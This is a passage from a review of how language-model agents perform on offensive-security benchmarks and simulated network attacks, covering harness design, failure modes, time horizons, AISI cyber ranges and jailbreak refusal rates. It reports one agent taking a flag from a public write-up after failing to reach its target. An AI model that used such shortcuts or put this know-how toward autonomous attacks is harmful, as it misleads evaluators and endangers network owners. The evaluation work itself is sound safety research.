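| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.5% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5% | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.0% | 7.5% | 8.2% |

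Without guidance, no model solved a puzzle that had taken the first team to solve it longer than 11 minutes. Of the puzzles that took the first team 11 minutes or less, 73% were solved by at least one model. The cut-off is sharp, but most people would need longer than these times, because the first team to finish is unusually fast.

With guidance, GPT-4o solved a puzzle that had taken the first team 52 minutes, whereas the longest one solved without guidance had taken 11 minutes. With three attempts and a more flexible terminal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved one that had taken the first team 2 hours and 3 minutes. But guidance raised the average score across the eight models only from 9.7% to 10.9%, and three models did worse with it. This is surprising, because the guiding questions revealed a good deal. In one example, the model has to identify which file contains a flaw, and the next question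 includes the file's name.

Splitting the puzzles into parts helped less than would be expected if the models failed mainly because they couldn't plan a long solution. Zhang and colleagues think the hard puzzles need insights that take experts a long time to reach. No model solved the hardest puzzle, even after guidance on the method. However, the guided version allowed only five actions per question, so a model could know how to get the flag but run out of actions before getting it.

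o1-preview answered more of the guiding questions than any other model, nearly half of them, and found only four flags. Partial credit and complete attacks are evidently different measures, and a ranking by one can differ from a ranking by the other.

### Attacks by Llama 3, and help for human attackers

In July 2024, Meta tested Llama 3 in two ways that came closer to real misuse. In the first, Wan and colleagues had the model choose and run its own commands to attack a Windows server with known vulnerabilities. The test covered the main phases of a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment.

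Across 85 runs, Llama 3 was good at identifying the services the server offered and sometimes recognised a vulnerability, but every attempt to exploit one failed. Wan and colleagues also report that the model showed no ability to keep its access or affect other machines on the network. This is weak evidence about those abilities, because the model never got in and so had no chance to use them. Starting the model inside the server would have tested the later phases more fairly. The researchers used no advanced prompting or agent framework, and they say a skilled attacker who did might have more success.

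The second test measured whether Llama 3 405B made people better attackers. Wan and colleagues recruited 62 Meta employees, half of them offensive security experts and half with technical jobs outside security. Each spent an hour on a Hack The Box challenge using only ordinary resources such as search engines, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty with the model's help.

| | Phases completed with the model | Time per phase with the model |
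|---|---|---|
| Novices | 22% more | About 9 minutes less |
| Experts | 6% fewer | Under 2 minutes less |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and no novice completed a whole challenge, with or without the model. Wan and colleagues conclude that any benefit to novices was marginal and inconsistent.

The trial could detect only a large effect, as the researchers acknowledge, so it can't rule out a moderate benefit to novices. A 22% gain would matter if it were real, but everyone used the model in the second hour, so the first hour's practice alone could account for it. Giving half of the volunteers the model first would have dealt with this problem. Other factors limited the model's benefit, since some volunteers were short of time in the second hour and some didn't like to interrupt its long answers. One expert found the model good at weighing up possible next steps but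 poor at identifying specific exploits, much as in the autonomous runs.

Reports on real attackers from this period also describe models helping with separate tasks. According to Wan and colleagues, Microsoft reported in 2024 that attackers might already be using language models to scout targets and look for vulnerabilities. Happe and Cito reviewed abuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, some of them published in 2025. Attackers used the models to look up information, write and debug malicious software, and produce phishing messages. The models made existing work faster, but Happe and Cito found no new methods of attack. By June 2025, OpenAI reported that attackers had begun to look into penetration testing driven by language models.

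In these cases a person carried the results from one step to the next, so the models' trouble with long attacks hardly mattered. The reports are incomplete, though, because a company can report only the misuse it detects on its own service and cannot see what people do with a model they have downloaded.

### How the attempts failed

The same few kinds of failure turn up in nearly all of these tests.

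Lost context was the main cause of failure in the first PentestGPT study. In the study by Isozaki and colleagues, by the time GPT-4o obtained the login details for a service, it had lost the earlier finding that the service existed. Happe and Cito describe a more extreme case from 2025, in which a model dropped its assigned task and began solving an unrelated security problem.

**Repeating dead ends.** Models often kept trying a method that wasn't working, most commonly guessing passwords. Deng and colleagues counted 235 pointless suggestions to guess passwords, with more from GPT-4 than from GPT-3.5 or Bard. They suspect that the models' training data included many news reports of break-ins that involved guessed passwords. If so, the models were suggesting attacks that people often write about, which may not suit the target machine.

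**Misusing tools.** Deng and colleagues found that models frequently picked a suitable tool but got its settings wrong. Shao and colleagues saw models use tools meant for compiled C programs on Python code, which can be read without them.

Some models suggested tools that don't exist. Others submitted made-up flags, which account for a quarter of GPT-4's failures on the university puzzles. A made-up flag does little harm in a test because the checker rejects it immediately. A false belief about the target is worse, because the agent gets no such correction when it wrongly rules out a service it could have used to get in. Deng and colleagues counted 40 cases in which a model misread the results of a scan.

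**Stopping early.** On the university puzzles, Claude 3 gave up in 53% of its failures, GPT-3.5 in 47% and GPT-4 in 38%. Shao and colleagues had included a give-up command in the harness to avoid unnecessary work. It's hard to know how many of those puzzles the models would have solved by continuing. In another 43% of its failures, Claude 3 kept going until it ran out of turns, so continuing did not guarantee a solution.

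Most of these are failures to recover, so they lower the earlier formula's r, the share of failed steps that the agent repairs.

### The model or the harness

Forgetting is the failure caused mostly by the harness, which left out earlier steps that a person would also need. In the test by Isozaki and colleagues, GPT-4o could take in 128,000 tokens, but PentestGPT showed it only the last five exchanges. The Cybench agent saw only the last three, and was limited to 15 actions on puzzles that had taken some human teams many hours.

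Llama 3.1 405B did better when Isozaki and colleagues improved the harness. They tested the model on two machines with 21 tasks in all, adding one improvement at a time.

| Harness | Tasks completed, of 21 |
|---|---|
| Original PentestGPT | 9 |
| With a running summary of everything found so far | 11 |
| With a structured to-do list as well | 12 |
| With passages from a hacking reference site as well | 14 |

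These are single runs on two machines, so no one step in the table is strong evidence, but the overall direction is plausible. The to-do list also caused a new problem on one machine, where the model filled the list with a long series of similar tasks and worked through them while ignoring the testers' corrections.

A harness can also lower a model's performance. When Deng and colleagues removed the part of PentestGPT that keeps the task tree, GPT-4 completed fewer sub-tasks than it had with no harness. On Cybench, a more flexible terminal raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 17.5% to 20% but lowered GPT-4o's from 17.5% to 10%. These changes amount to one puzzle and three puzzles respectively, so chance could explain much of them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that whether extra options help or hinder a model depends on how thoughtfully it uses them.

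Evaluators therefore have to fit the harness to the model. The US and UK AI safety institutes found this when they tested o1 in late 2024, having already tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An evaluator may not find the best harness in the limited time before a model's release.

In December 2024, Turtayev and colleagues at Palisade Research scored 95% on InterCode-CTF, nine months after DeepMind had reported 29%. This is the best-known case of a new harness overturning an old score. Part of the difference comes from using GPT-4o instead of Gemini 1.0, so GPT-4o's own improvement between the old harness and the new one is better evidence of the harness's effect. Some of the old harness's faults were mundane. For example, agents often found the flag but ran out of turns before they could submit it.

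But with the better harness, the agent often solved a puzzle in one or two turns, so this result doesn't show whether a good harness would have let the same model complete a ten-step attack.

The gains from a harness were smaller on whole machines. *AutoPentest* describes a harness that gave GPT-4o extra tools and reference material and let it work largely by itself on three Hack The Box machines. GPT-4o completed between 15% and 25% of the sub-tasks, slightly more than a person did by copying commands and results to and from ChatGPT. The harness cost $96.20 to run, compared with $20 for a month's subscription to ChatGPT.

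Fixation and dead ends look more like weaknesses of the models. Deng and colleagues argue that a larger context window would not fix them, because a model may still focus on recent material even when the whole history fits. Later evidence supports this. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026), Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues tested ten moderately priced models that could each take in at least 250,000 tokens, and some still repeated failing commands, started over or gave up early.

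Happe and Cito describe the problem as one of reliability. They think models have enough knowledge to break into systems, partly because penetration testing consists largely of recognising familiar patterns. More than 90% of the world's thousand largest companies manage their user accounts with the same Microsoft software, and many public write-ups explain how to attack it. But the same agent finds different ways in when it attacks the same test system twice. Running it many times would help, but it would also cost more and give defenders more chances to notice the attack.

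It is unclear whether this kind of unreliability comes from the model or the harness. Happe and Cito cite a finding that changing only the format of a prompt, for example from plain text to a structured file, changed GPT-3.5's results by as much as 40%. An evaluator who tried only one format could not have known whether it was a good one.

The most direct evidence that a harness can help with long attacks came in early 2025, just after the period covered here, when Singer and colleagues had models attack simulated networks of many computers. According to Happe and Cito, the researchers put a layer of software between the model and its tools, so that the model could give simpler instructions and leave the details to the software. With this layer, even smaller models succeeded, and larger ones did better than before. The layer took over much of the work in which earlier models had made mistakes,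 so the success was the combined system's. That distinction matters when measuring the model's own ability, though not to an attacker.

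## What the baseline says about later agentic systems

In 2024, the best model solved 17.5% of Cybench's professional puzzles on its own. By November 2025, the best published score was 82%. The models had clearly improved, but evaluators had also changed the harnesses, the budgets and sometimes the set of puzzles, so the difference between the two scores doesn't measure how much better the models had become.

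### What changed besides the models

*The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026) explains that early models struggled with compiled programs, couldn't operate a debugger and often committed to a wrong first guess. Better harnesses, which ran tools and returned the results, eased all three problems. Context windows also grew, from about 8,000–16,000 tokens in the first widely used models to nearly a million in some models of early 2026.

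Players report a jump in competition results around January and February 2026. Macaulay and colleagues link it more to larger context windows than to any one model, but this is hard to verify because two of the strongest models of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, came out in the same period.

Token budgets vary widely. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, caps models at 2.5 million tokens per task in one set of tests and allows up to 100 million in another. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that recent models gain the most from larger budgets. If so, the measured gap between an old model and a new one grows with the budget, and its size depends partly on the limit the evaluator chooses.

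Refusals are a bigger problem for capability testing than they were in 2024, when GPT-4o complied with nearly every request to write an exploit for a teaching lab. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, which try to get around a model's restrictions. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. An outsider testing the public versions might find that the stronger model solves fewer tasks. Government evaluators can avoid this by testing with the safeguards off, but their results then apply to a model that ordinary users don't have.

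Public puzzles also become easier as their solutions spread. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao et al., 2026) cites results from CTFusion, a benchmark that uses live competitions. Agents scored 14.4% on the reused NYU puzzles and 6.3% on live ones. The live puzzles may have been harder, so memorized solutions may not explain the whole difference. In another CTFusion test, web search raised an agent's score from 12.59% to 24.07%, and several of the flags it submitted came from published solutions.

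The same pattern appears with real vulnerabilities. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scores 100% on the public version of ExploitBench but 39.0% on a version built from vulnerabilities from the previous three months.

Contamination usually exaggerates progress, because the old puzzles are more likely to be in a newer model's training data. Refusals and tight token limits tend to hide progress. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

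### What a fair comparison needs

The best design would run the old and new models in both the old and new harnesses, on tasks neither model has seen, with the same budget and number of attempts. The most informative run is the old model in the new harness. If it does nearly as well as the new model in that harness, most of the improvement came from the harness.

Even this design may not give one figure for how much better the new model is. GPT-4 Turbo beat GPT-3.5 Turbo by 0.01 on Meta's buffer-overflow tests without tools and by 0.67 with the Naptime harness, so the size of its advantage depended on the harness. The new harness may also be a poor fit for the old model. Evaluators would have to adapt it to each model, as the US and UK institutes did for o1, and report what they changed.

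Often the old model is no longer publicly available. In *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) tested models released since 2019 on five sets of tasks. Peters wanted to include GPT-4 and the early Gemini and Claude models, but their developers had withdrawn public access. For these models, outside researchers now have to rely on scores from 2023 and 2024 that they can't reproduce.

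AISI has come closest to a consistent series of results. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) compares models from GPT-3.5 Turbo onwards on the easier half of AISI's own hacking puzzles. Each model could use up to 2.5 million tokens per run, though the older models had ten runs and the newer ones five. On expert-level puzzles, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, whereas no model had completed any before April 2025. That comparison is less controlled, because the expert-level chart starts with models from August 2025, which had up to 50 million tokens, and AISI gives no budget for the earlier failures.

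### How agents obtain their flags

A fair comparison also has to use the same definition of success. Milner and colleagues examined 1,435 attempts by six of the strongest models of mid-2026 on 240 puzzles from four benchmarks, including InterCode-CTF and Cybench. For each attempt, they put the agent's actions and the computer's responses in order, then looked for the first action that actually attacked the target and the first place the flag appeared.

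A solution counted as genuine if the flag came from the target after an attack. Two language models judged the attempts, and human reviewers decided cases where the flag first appeared in the agent's own reasoning. Security researchers re-judged a sample of 92 attempts without seeing the original verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the "genuine" verdicts and 86.7% of the verdicts that an agent had got the flag without an attack.

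| How the agent got the flag | Share of 1,056 flags |
|---|---|
| It carried out an attack | 72.9% |
| It worked out the answer by reasoning, without running an attack | 10.9% |
| Neither | 16.2% |

In 151 of the unsupported cases, the flag was exposed, so the agent could read it without attacking anything. Only 17 involved remembering the flag or looking it up. In one of those, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the server it was supposed to attack, so it found the competition organisers' public write-up and took the flag from there.

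However, the figure of 17 doesn't measure all contamination, because a model that remembers a published solution and carries out its steps would count as having made a genuine attack. Traces can show that an agent did the work, but not whether it worked out the method itself.

Counting only executed attacks lowered the six models' scores by 17.4% to 22.6% and changed their ranking. The reduction varied much more by benchmark than by model. On Cybench, 31.0% of flags were unsupported, the highest share of the four benchmarks.

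This allows a rough test of the rise in Cybench scores from 17.5% in 2024 to 82%. If 31% of the flags behind the 82% score were unsupported and every 2024 flag was genuine, the corrected score would be about 57%, still more than three times the 2024 score. Shortcuts of this kind therefore can't explain most of the increase.

The same study also shows how much scores can fall when test conditions change. The typical model found only 36% of the Cybench flags, although the models tested were newer than the one that scored 82%. Milner and colleagues used a different harness and stopped each attempt once it had cost $3, and in at least one case the target was unreachable. Comparing only the 17.5% from 2024 with the 36% from 2026 would make progress look slow.

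### Cybench after 2024

The fullest published account of the rise in Cybench scores is *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, a late 2025 paper by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. The paper reports that the best score rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. Most models still scored below 25% in late 2024, and scores rose fastest in the second half of 2025.

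Developers reported most of the scores themselves, using subsets of the puzzles, and the benchmark's maintainers lowered some older scores because of contamination. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the 82% with one attempt per puzzle. The scores come from different tests with the same name, but the choice of puzzles alone is unlikely to explain such a steep rise.

Irregular also has private tasks, which models are much less likely to have seen. Its hard tasks require a model to find and exploit flaws from start to finish, sometimes by combining several. Success on them stayed near zero until mid-2025 and then rose to about 60% by late autumn. Irregular changed its harnesses over the period and attributes part of the rise to those changes, along with better reasoning and training data.

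Models had been improving steadily on Irregular's easy and medium tasks while their scores on the hard ones hardly moved. Because a test that is far too hard can't measure such progress, the flat Cybench scores of 2024 are poor evidence that models had stopped improving. A forecast that scores would stay flat in 2025 would have been badly wrong.

Once models could do some of the tasks in a benchmark, scores could change within months. In a later update, Peters cites OpenAI's results for GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. From the first model to the second, the score rose from 40% to 80% on *CVE-Bench*, the set of critical web flaws on which GPT-4o had done poorly, and from 27% to 76% on OpenAI's own hacking puzzles.

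### Measuring progress in human time

A time horizon avoids some of the trouble with tests that are too hard or too easy. It is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes half the time. METR developed the method for software tasks. Researchers record or estimate how long each task takes a person, run the model on all of them, and fit a curve that falls as the tasks get longer. If t is the human time for a task, h is the model's horizon and a sets how steeply success falls, the curve can take the form

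$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{a}}$$

A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds on half of one-hour tasks. If a = 1, it succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) recommends the whole curve as a more complete summary than the halfway point. It gives GPT-4's horizon on software tasks as four minutes.

Peters applied the method to offensive security and found in July 2025 that the best models had a horizon of six minutes, and that the horizon had been doubling about every five months. Each model had one attempt per task and at most 15 or 25 tool calls on the hacking puzzles. The small model o4-mini did slightly better than the larger o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Peters attributes mostly to chance.

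A much larger figure followed within a year. Peters writes in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering* that the work led to a non-profit, Lyptus Research, which based its next study on ten professional security practitioners. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the study found that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had horizons of about three hours with two million tokens per task. The horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024.

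Model progress explains only part of the jump from six minutes to three hours. The best models in the first study came out between April and June 2025, and those in the second came out in February 2026. At one doubling every five months, ten months of progress would quadruple six minutes to 24, but Lyptus measured nearly eight times that.

Most of the remaining gap probably comes from differences in the studies' human times. The table compares the range of times each study assigned to the same five benchmarks. The later figures come from *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the Lyptus study.

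| Benchmark | Peters, 2025 | Lyptus, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench (very short commands) | 1 to 30 seconds | 5 seconds to 5.6 minutes |
| NL2Bash (longer commands) | 4 seconds to 4 minutes | 9.5 seconds to 18.3 minutes |
| InterCode-CTF | 10 seconds to 10 minutes | 4.5 to 41.3 minutes |
| NYU CTF Bench | 2 minutes to 6 hours | 35.4 minutes to 6.8 hours |
| Cybench | 2 minutes to 25 hours | 37.4 minutes to 6.3 hours |

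Peters kept Cybench's first-solve times, which are unusually fast, and used them as a guide when estimating many of the other times with AI help. The easiest Cybench puzzle takes two minutes on that scale and 37 minutes on Lyptus's, so the same model, if it can solve that puzzle, looks far more capable in the second study. In comments on the first study, Peters agreed that the fast reference times could be a significant reason for the short horizons.

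The longest Cybench time is 25 hours in the competition data but 6.3 hours in Lyptus's. Lyptus may have left out the hardest puzzles, or the competition time may be too long, because a team can spend hours on other puzzles before starting the one recorded as taking a day.

Changing the human time estimates affects the doubling time much less than it affects the horizons. If every task took a person ten times longer than the researchers had thought, every model's horizon would be ten times longer, but the doubling time would stay the same. This is probably why the two studies report similar recent doubling times, 5 and 5.7 months, despite very different horizons. Changes that vary from task to task, like those for Cybench, can still alter the doubling time somewhat.

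The token limit also affects the measured horizon. When Lyptus reran GPT-5.3 Codex on the tasks it had failed, with ten million tokens instead of two million, the model's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At one doubling every 5.7 months, that increase would take about ten months of progress. Some of the gain must come from the second attempt rather than the extra tokens, because rerunning only the failed tasks can only add successes.

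AISI's estimates use a stricter standard of 80% reliability. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, reached that standard on tasks that take experts 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. They solved nearly all of AISI's longest tasks even with the 2.5-million-token limit, and only six tasks in the suite take people eight hours or more, so it can no longer measure how good these models are.

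### Estimating the horizon at the end of 2024

Running the Lyptus trend backwards gives an estimate for the best models of December 2024, which is 14 months before February 2026:

$$2^{14/5.7}\approx 5.5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{3.1\text{ hours}}{5.5}\approx 34\text{ minutes}$$

The other two studies allow the same calculation. Working back from Peters's six minutes in June 2025, with a doubling time of five months, gives about three minutes. Working back nine months from AISI's 16 minutes, with a doubling time of 4.7 months, gives about four minutes at 80% reliability. If a = 1 in the earlier formula, the 50% horizon is four times as long, or about 17 minutes.

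| Starting point | Source of the human times | Estimated horizon, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Peters, June 2025 | Mostly estimates guided by elite teams' times | 3 minutes |
| AISI, September 2025 | Over a third timed, the rest estimated by experts | 17 minutes |
| Lyptus, February 2026 | A study with ten professionals | 34 minutes |

Cybench scores provide a check on the highest estimate, a 34-minute horizon. On Lyptus's scale, Cybench puzzles take between 37 minutes and 6.3 hours. With a 34-minute horizon and a = 1, a model would solve 48% of 37-minute puzzles and 8% of 6.3-hour puzzles. It would solve 22% of two-hour puzzles, which are roughly in the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale. The best score in 2024 was 17.5%, which would correspond to a horizon of about 25 minutes at two hours per puzzle.

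The two figures are close, given how rough the calculation is. The 34-minute estimate may be too high because it starts from Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which Jack Clark points out in *Import AI 452* were both above the trend line. The Cybench agent's tight limits on actions and memory probably lowered the 2024 score, so 25 minutes may be too low.

The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* describes AISI's chart of time horizons, on which o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are near the bottom. Their position is consistent with a horizon of minutes, but isn't precise enough to distinguish 17 minutes from 34. All three estimates imply that the best models of 2024 could do offensive tasks that would take a professional up to about half an hour, but would rarely complete any that took a full day.

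### From a small network to a hardened one

AISI's simulated networks, called cyber ranges, test the long attacks on which the 2024 models did worst. The first, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small company that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes its 32 steps, which run from exploring the network to removing data from a protected database and require the agent to move between several machines. The model works in a fairly simple harness that provides standard security tools and condenses earlier material so that a long run fits in the context window.

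In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. By May, a newer version had completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. That version also completed AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10.

AISI also ran GPT-4o on The Last Ones ten times, with up to ten million tokens per run, and it never finished. This is a direct comparison of a 2024 model with a 2026 model on the same task, though Mythos Preview had ten times the token budget. GPT-4o might have got further with more tokens, but AISI found that newer models make the best use of them.

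On a 32-step attack, a small gain in reliability per step can greatly increase the chance of finishing. If every step were equally hard and any unrepaired mistake ended the run, a model would need 96.3% reliability per step to have a 30% chance of completing the attack, and 98.4% to have a 60% chance. The real steps are not equally hard. A model with 96.3% reliability on every step would complete about 18 steps on average, but Mythos Preview completed 22, so its failures were probably concentrated at a few difficult steps late in the attack.

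AISI warned in April that The Last Ones lacked important features of real networks. It had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model started with network access and was not penalized for actions that would normally trigger an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

The next test, a range called Zero Energy, was considerably harder. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps. The range follows many of the usual recommendations for defending a network, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, reviewed its design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses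 that the builders did not plant a route for the model to find.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence of reliability under these conditions. If the true success rate were below 78%, twelve straight successes would happen less than one time in twenty. The models also formed and tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. The 2024 models had often just repeated a failing command.

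AISI got this result with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so members of the public couldn't expect the same performance. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching the network. A team might have noticed an intruder during a typical run, which lasted 15 hours.

### Would the trend lines have predicted this?

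AISI estimated the length of The Last Ones at 20 hours, so we can use it to roughly test the horizon trends as forecasts. If a trend is right, the best model should succeed at The Last Ones about half the time when the model's horizon reaches 20 hours. The dates below come from extending each trend forward.

| Starting point | Limit on the model | Predicted date for 20 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes, June 2025 (Peters) | 15 to 25 tool calls | August 2028 |
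| 3.1 hours, February 2026 (Lyptus) | 2 million tokens | May 2027 |
| 10.5 hours, February 2026 (Lyptus, with failures run again) | 10 million tokens | July 2026 |

The newer Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts by May 2026. The first forecast's date was more than two years too late and the second's was a year too late. Both used a doubling time that was about right for the period they covered, and the error came mainly from starting points that were too low. With a larger token budget, the Lyptus figure comes within two months of the actual date, although AISI's runs allowed ten times as many tokens as that budget.

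One range isn't enough to judge the method, and AISI's 20 hours is an estimate. But errors in the human times or the token budget can shift a forecast by years, so old scores are a risky starting point unless the evaluator has also tried generous limits.

### Which conclusions from 2024 held

Several researchers were right about where improvement would come from. Bhatt and colleagues expected exploitation skill to grow with general coding ability, and models have since become much better at both. Steenhoek and colleagues thought reasoning models were a promising approach, and AISI dates the start of its faster trend to their appearance in late 2024. Reasoning may not have caused that change, because harnesses and training data improved over the same period.

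Glazunov and Brand's concern that restrictive tests might miss a breakthrough also looks justified. Macaulay and colleagues describe a more recent example, in which the organisers of a university competition for beginners told them that no AI policy was needed because language models weren't much help. Afterwards, Macaulay and colleagues built an agent as an experiment, and it solved twenty of the challenges in under ten minutes.

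The claim that models were poor at building exploits accurately described GPT-4 in 2023, but it soon went out of date. *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Heelan, January 2026) describes agents that built more than 40 different exploits across six scenarios. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four. Heelan expects that attackers will soon be limited by how many tokens they can process rather than how many hackers they employ.

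Models' difficulty with long attacks also proved temporary. At the end of 2025, Irregular wrote that models still had trouble keeping to a plan, remembering the state of a network and changing course after a dead end, much as Deng and colleagues had found in 2023. It also warned against treating those weaknesses as stable, and within about five months Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones.

Meta's finding that Llama 3 gave novices little help held true for longer, but only for chatbots. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a study where people spent up to eight hours on hacking puzzles with the best chatbots of August 2025. Both novices and technically skilled users found the harder puzzles very difficult. People without security expertise can now solve all of those puzzles with an agent such as Claude Code. Participants in Meta's trial had to understand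 the model's advice and carry it out themselves, and an agent removes most of that work.

The expectation that models would mainly make familiar attacks cheaper has held up better so far, at least for ordinary criminals. In November 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency said that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that the agents' tools gave typical attackers no new capability (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). This account covers the attacks that defenders have seen, often carried out with cheap open models, and is little evidence of what the strongest models could do. On Zero Energy, those models found routes that nobody had planted.

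Glazunov and Brand also thought that finding the right place to look in a large real system would remain difficult, and recent results partly support them. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers tests in which models search real software and hardware for unknown flaws and try to reach a particular security goal.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
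| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra still failed most of the medium and hard challenges and all of the elite ones. Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so Irregular's difficulty ratings do not reliably predict which challenges models will solve next.
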